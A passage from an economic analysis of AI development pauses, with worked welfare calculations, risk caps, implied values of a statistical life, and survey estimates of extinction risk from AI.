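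In this model, a pause can reduce the risk even if the laboratory learns nothing during it. A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. Waiting adds little risk at that stage because early systems are not very dangerous, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later spends less time at the more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the existing system is by then so dangerous that waiting adds more risk than it removes. A pause that begins in month 15 adds 7.7 percentage points.

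If danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could cancel this benefit. Slowing down throughout also differs from pausing early. When safety research has no effect, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 points, because people spend longer with every system, including the most dangerous ones.

A monthly cap guarantees less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at 0.049 for all 30 months, the total risk would be

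1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30) = 77%,

which is higher than the risk at full speed. Gan's policy does much better because its hazard stays far below the cap most of the time. A limit on total risk over the whole period would close this gap, though a regulator would still need some way to measure the hazard.

Competition is a further difficulty. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing laboratories with the same three under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. The rule lengthens development from 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk from 75% to 4.1%. A laboratory that slows down unilaterally achieves much less, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

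A pause agreed between countries may only last for a limited time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. As computing power grows during a joint pause, a country that secretly cheats could catch up or pull ahead more quickly, so deterring cheating requires more monitoring. In the main example, both countries have reason to keep cooperating for 18.9 months, or 25.5 if they also commit to verified safety research. A cap in the leading country alone can raise global risk, because it slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and both countries have very capable AI.

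### The price inside a cap

Gan puts no price on risk, but choosing between two of the policies implies one. At the assumed productivity, customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of services under the version of learning first with the smallest loss, which leaves an 8% risk. They lose 13% under the version with a full year of learning, which leaves a 2% risk. Both versions keep the hazard under the cap, but choosing the stricter one means giving up another 8.9% of the value to remove six more percentage points of risk.

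Suppose these services are worth $10 trillion to Americans, and that losing control of AI would kill everyone. The extra cost is $890 billion, and six percentage points of risk amount to 20.4 million expected deaths among 340 million Americans. Dividing gives

$890 billion ÷ 20.4 million = about $44,000 per life.

A regulator who picks the cheaper version implicitly values a statistical life at less than $44,000. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, with the hazards reduced in proportion to the risk at full speed.

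| Risk at full speed | Extra risk removed by the stricter version | Price per life if services are worth $10 trillion | Price per life if services are worth $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 points | $44,000 | $440,000 |
| 25% | 1.3 points | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 5% | 0.23 points | $1.1 million | $11 million |

At an ordinary American value of about $10 million, the stricter version is worth its cost in every case except the last, where $100 trillion is about two-thirds of five years of American GDP. Multiplying by the VSL exaggerates the value of removing a large risk, but that doesn't change the answer here. With γ = 2 and Jones's value for a remaining life, people would give up 68% of their consumption for five years to remove six percentage points of risk. That is about $65 trillion, far more than the stricter version costs.

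When the risk is this large, officials who disagree about γ and ρ can still agree on a strict cap, and they lose little by leaving the disagreement unresolved. A cap is less suitable when the danger is smaller or safety research goes badly. Under one of Gan's rules, the laboratory slows down just enough to stay below the cap. This takes a year of delay if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A fixed pause instead keeps the delay constant and lets the remaining risk vary. To decide how much extra delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, the regulator has to compare the two, and a price provides that comparison.

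Gan's measure of lost services also leaves out people who die waiting for cures. The stricter version delays development by 4.5 months more than the cheaper one, which could lead to up to 23 million more deaths worldwide at today's death rate. If the risk at full speed is 75%, the six percentage points the stricter version removes save 480 million lives on average. If that risk is 5%, the stricter version saves only about 19 million, so it could cause more deaths than it prevents.

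## What a one-year pause must achieve: a worked calculation

Suppose a company can launch an AI today that would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a 2% chance of killing everyone at once. If the government orders a one-year pause instead, growth stays at 2% for that year and the company then launches at a lower risk. How much lower must the risk be to make up for the lost year of faster growth?

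The calculation below uses Jones's welfare formula and most of his numbers. It extends his model to cover delay, which he lists among the things he left out.

### The case of γ = 2, line by line

Let δ be the risk of launching now, and Δ the amount by which the pause lowers it. The two choices are equally good when

(1 − δ) × U(now) = W + e^(−r) × (1 − δ + Δ) × U(one year later).

Here U is total welfare after a successful launch, W is the welfare of the pause year, and r is the effective discount rate. With γ = 2 and a year of life worth six times a year's consumption today,

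U = 7/r − 1/(c × (r + g)),

where c is consumption at the launch relative to today, and g is growth after it. Set r at 2%.

1. If the company launches now, c is 1 and U is 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.67. Multiplying by the 98% chance of survival gives 334.83.
2. During the pause year, utility rises from 6 to about 6.02. After discounting, W is 5.95.
3. By the end of that year, c is 1.0202 and U is 350 − 8.17 = 341.83. A year's discounting reduces this to 335.06.
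4. The chance of survival after the pause must therefore be at least (334.83 − 5.95)/335.06 = 98.16%.

The risk has to fall from 2% to 1.84%, a cut of 0.16 percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, that saves about 12 million lives on average.

With γ = 1, the formula is

U = (6 + log c)/r + g/r².

Launching now is worth 300 + 250 = 550, or 539 after allowing for the 2% risk of extinction. Launching a year later is worth 551, which discounting reduces to 540.09. The pause year itself adds 5.95 whether or not humanity survives the launch. To break even, the chance of survival after the pause must therefore be (539 − 5.95)/540.09 = 98.70%, so the pause has to reduce the risk by 0.70 percentage points, more than a third.

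If AI also lowers mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, the effective discount rate after the launch is half a percentage point lower. The table gives the break-even cut in percentage points for each case.

| Effective rate before launch | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 1, half the mortality | γ = 2, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
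| 5% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 0.79 |

(With an effective rate of 0.5%, halving mortality brings the rate after launch to zero and makes welfare infinite. The figure of 0.49 is the limit as that rate approaches zero.)

Suppose planners agree that a year of safety work would lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points, from 2% to 1.6%. They could still disagree about whether to pause. At an effective rate of 2%, a planner with γ = 1 should refuse the pause, and a planner with γ = 2 should accept it. If AI would also halve mortality, the planner with γ = 2 should refuse too. At an effective rate of 0.5%, a planner with γ = 1 who expects no medical gains should accept.

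### Where the numbers come from

A shortcut gives nearly the same results and makes the reasons easier to see:

Δ ≈ (1 − δ) × (fall in mortality + lost growth × ε) − δ × u/U.

In this formula, u is the utility of a year of life today, and ε is the percentage by which U rises when consumption rises by 1%. With γ = 2 and an effective rate of 2%, ε is 8.33/341.67, or 0.024. Losing eight percentage points of growth for a year therefore reduces the future's value by about 0.2%. With γ = 1, ε is 0.091, and the same lost growth reduces the future's value by almost four times as much. A lower discount rate reduces ε because it adds more to the value of being alive in the future than to the value of being slightly richer.

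The last term is a small benefit of the pause. If the launch is going to kill everyone, the pause gives people another year of life first. At a 2% risk, this benefit is worth about 0.04 points when γ is 2.

If AI would halve a death rate of 1%, a one-year pause means that one person in 200 dies who would otherwise have lived. The pause has to save about that many people before it can make up for any lost growth, so the break-even cut for γ = 2 nearly quadruples when AI brings cures.

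### A smaller gain from AI

Growth of 10% is well above what most forecasters expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and other experts to imagine that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the experts expected American growth of about 4% a year by 2050, and the economists among them expected 3.5%. In a June and July 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast that, if AI progress is rapid, advanced economies will grow 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

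If growth is 5% instead of 10%, with no change in mortality, the break-even cut at an effective rate of 2% falls from 0.70 to 0.32 points for γ = 1 and from 0.16 to 0.09 points for γ = 2. A pause that removes 0.4 points is then worthwhile for both values of γ. Growth of 30% would raise the break-even cuts to 1.31 and 0.21 points.

The experts in the 2026 survey also expected smaller medical gains than Jones assumes. They put American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Jones's model starts from a life expectancy of 100, so a ten-year gain corresponds to mortality of 0.91% instead of 1%. With 5% growth, the break-even cuts are then 0.41 points for γ = 1 and 0.18 for γ = 2. Even these are probably too high, because the whole gain arrives at launch in the model, while the experts expect it to take decades.

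Forecasts like these make a pause much easier to justify. But they may underestimate a superintelligence, which could do things no earlier technology did, so the cases with 10% growth and half the mortality are still worth considering.

### Estimates of the starting risk

The 2% risk in the example is arbitrary, and experts disagree greatly about the real figure. Jones cites a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which polled 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% for two of the questions and 10% for the third.

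The 10% came from the question about people losing control of advanced AI systems. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the answer should have been lower than for AI advances in general. Different people answered each question, but hundreds answered every one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why it was higher. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 5% figure as robust because differently worded questions got similar answers. The figure is good evidence that a typical researcher takes the danger seriously, but not that the risk is 5% rather than 10%.

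The median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less disagreement. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably largely repeating human estimates, and their agreement adds little evidence about the risk.

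Superforecasters, who have a history of unusually accurate predictions, gave much lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Results on shorter-term questions don't settle which group to believe, because by mid-2025 the two had done about equally well overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

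*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three far higher estimates from people who work on AI safety. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

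Williams's condition matters because the calculation needs the risk of launching now, whereas most surveys collect estimates of the overall risk, which account for any precautions people will take. If respondents already expect a pause or strict regulation, their answers understate the risk of going ahead without either. But the researchers' answers also cover permanent disempowerment, which might leave people alive, so they overstate the risk of extinction itself.

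This table repeats the calculation for several starting risks, with 10% growth after launch and an effective rate of 2%.

| Starting risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 1, half the mortality | γ = 2, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 0.73 | 0.19 | 1.13 | 0.65 |
| 3% (tournament AI experts' median) | 0.68 | 0.14 | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| 5% (researchers' median, two questions) | 0.64 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
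| 10% (researchers' median, third question) | 0.55 | None | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 16.2% (researchers' mean, general question) | 0.44 | None | 0.84 | 0.34 |

The required cut changes fairly slowly in percentage points but a great deal as a share of the risk. If the risk is 0.38%, a pause must remove half of it when γ is 2 and AI brings only wealth. In the other three cases, the pause isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely. If the risk is 10%, removing a tenth of it is enough in every case.

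"None" means that the pause is worthwhile even if it doesn't lower the risk. With γ = 2 and no medical gains, this is true when the starting risk is above about 9.9%, because another year of ordinary life is worth more than getting rich a year sooner. This planner would prefer never to launch if the risk is above 4.9%. The calculation understates the value of a pause in such cases because it assumes the company launches when the year ends.

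Suppose a year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. The pause is then worthwhile if the starting risk is above these levels:

- 1.6% with γ = 2
- 5.5% with γ = 2 and half the mortality
- 6.2% with γ = 1
- 9.6% with γ = 1 and half the mortality

The pause passes in only one of the four cases at the researchers' lower median of 5%, but in all four at 10%. Whether it passes could therefore depend on how the survey question was worded.

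The choice between the median and the mean could also change the result. A planner who gives every researcher's answer equal weight should use the mean, because expected utility depends on the average probability. The mean is 16.2%, and at that probability the pause passes easily in all four cases. But a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, and a planner who thinks those researchers are badly mistaken should give their answers less weight.

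### Whether a year would lower the risk enough

These surveys provide more evidence about the size of the danger than about how a pause would change it. The closest evidence on a pause comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 and 2% if it is slow. Many forecasters explained that fast progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

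The gap is eight percentage points. At an effective rate of 2%, the cuts in the first table range from 0.16 to 1.10 points, or between 2% and 14% of that gap. It seems plausible that a well-used year could achieve a cut in this range. But the forecasts compare two very different worlds, and a one-year pause wouldn't turn one into the other. Most of these catastrophes would also leave survivors.

AI researchers were divided about speed. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 39% a faster one and 27% the current one. This was well before today's most capable systems existed, and Grace and colleagues didn't specify how anyone would use the time gained by slowing down.

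### What the example leaves out

The pause year may also be dangerous. If it carries a 0.1% chance that everyone dies from a threat that a successful launch would have removed, such as an engineered pandemic, each break-even cut at the 2% rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points. For γ = 2 without medical gains, the cut rises from 0.16 to 0.25 points.

A rival might also cheat and launch during the pause. This does little harm if the rival launches immediately and is just as careful, since people then get the same AI at the same risk as without the pause. A more reckless rival would raise the risk. If there is a 10% chance that one launches at once with a 3% risk of extinction, then with γ = 2 the pause must cut the risk by 0.27 percentage points in the cases where everyone complies.

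Unequal gains would instead lower the break-even cut. If only half the population had 10% growth while the rest stayed at 2%, the cut would fall from 0.70 to 0.41 points for γ = 1 and from 0.16 to 0.06 for γ = 2. Some such inequality is likely. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of benefits expected rapid AI progress to raise growth much less in developing economies than in advanced ones. Existing AI could also keep growth above 2% during the pause, which would lower the cut further.

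The calculation's largest omission is the possibility that the pause becomes permanent, which Bostrom fears. With γ = 2 and no medical gains, never launching reduces expected welfare only from 334.8 to 325. A 10% chance of a permanent pause raises the break-even cut in risk from 0.16 to 0.48 percentage points, which is high but still possible. With γ = 1, never launching reduces welfare from 539 to 350, and the same 10% chance makes the pause a mistake even if it would otherwise remove the whole 2% risk.

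If AI would bring only wealth, a pause that removes the whole risk is acceptable as long as its chance of becoming permanent is at most 39% with γ = 2, or 3.6% with γ = 1. If AI would also halve mortality, the limit is 4.8% with γ = 2 and 1.5% with γ = 1. A government that wants a one-year pause therefore needs to be very confident that it can end the pause, unless AI brings only wealth and γ is around 2 or higher.
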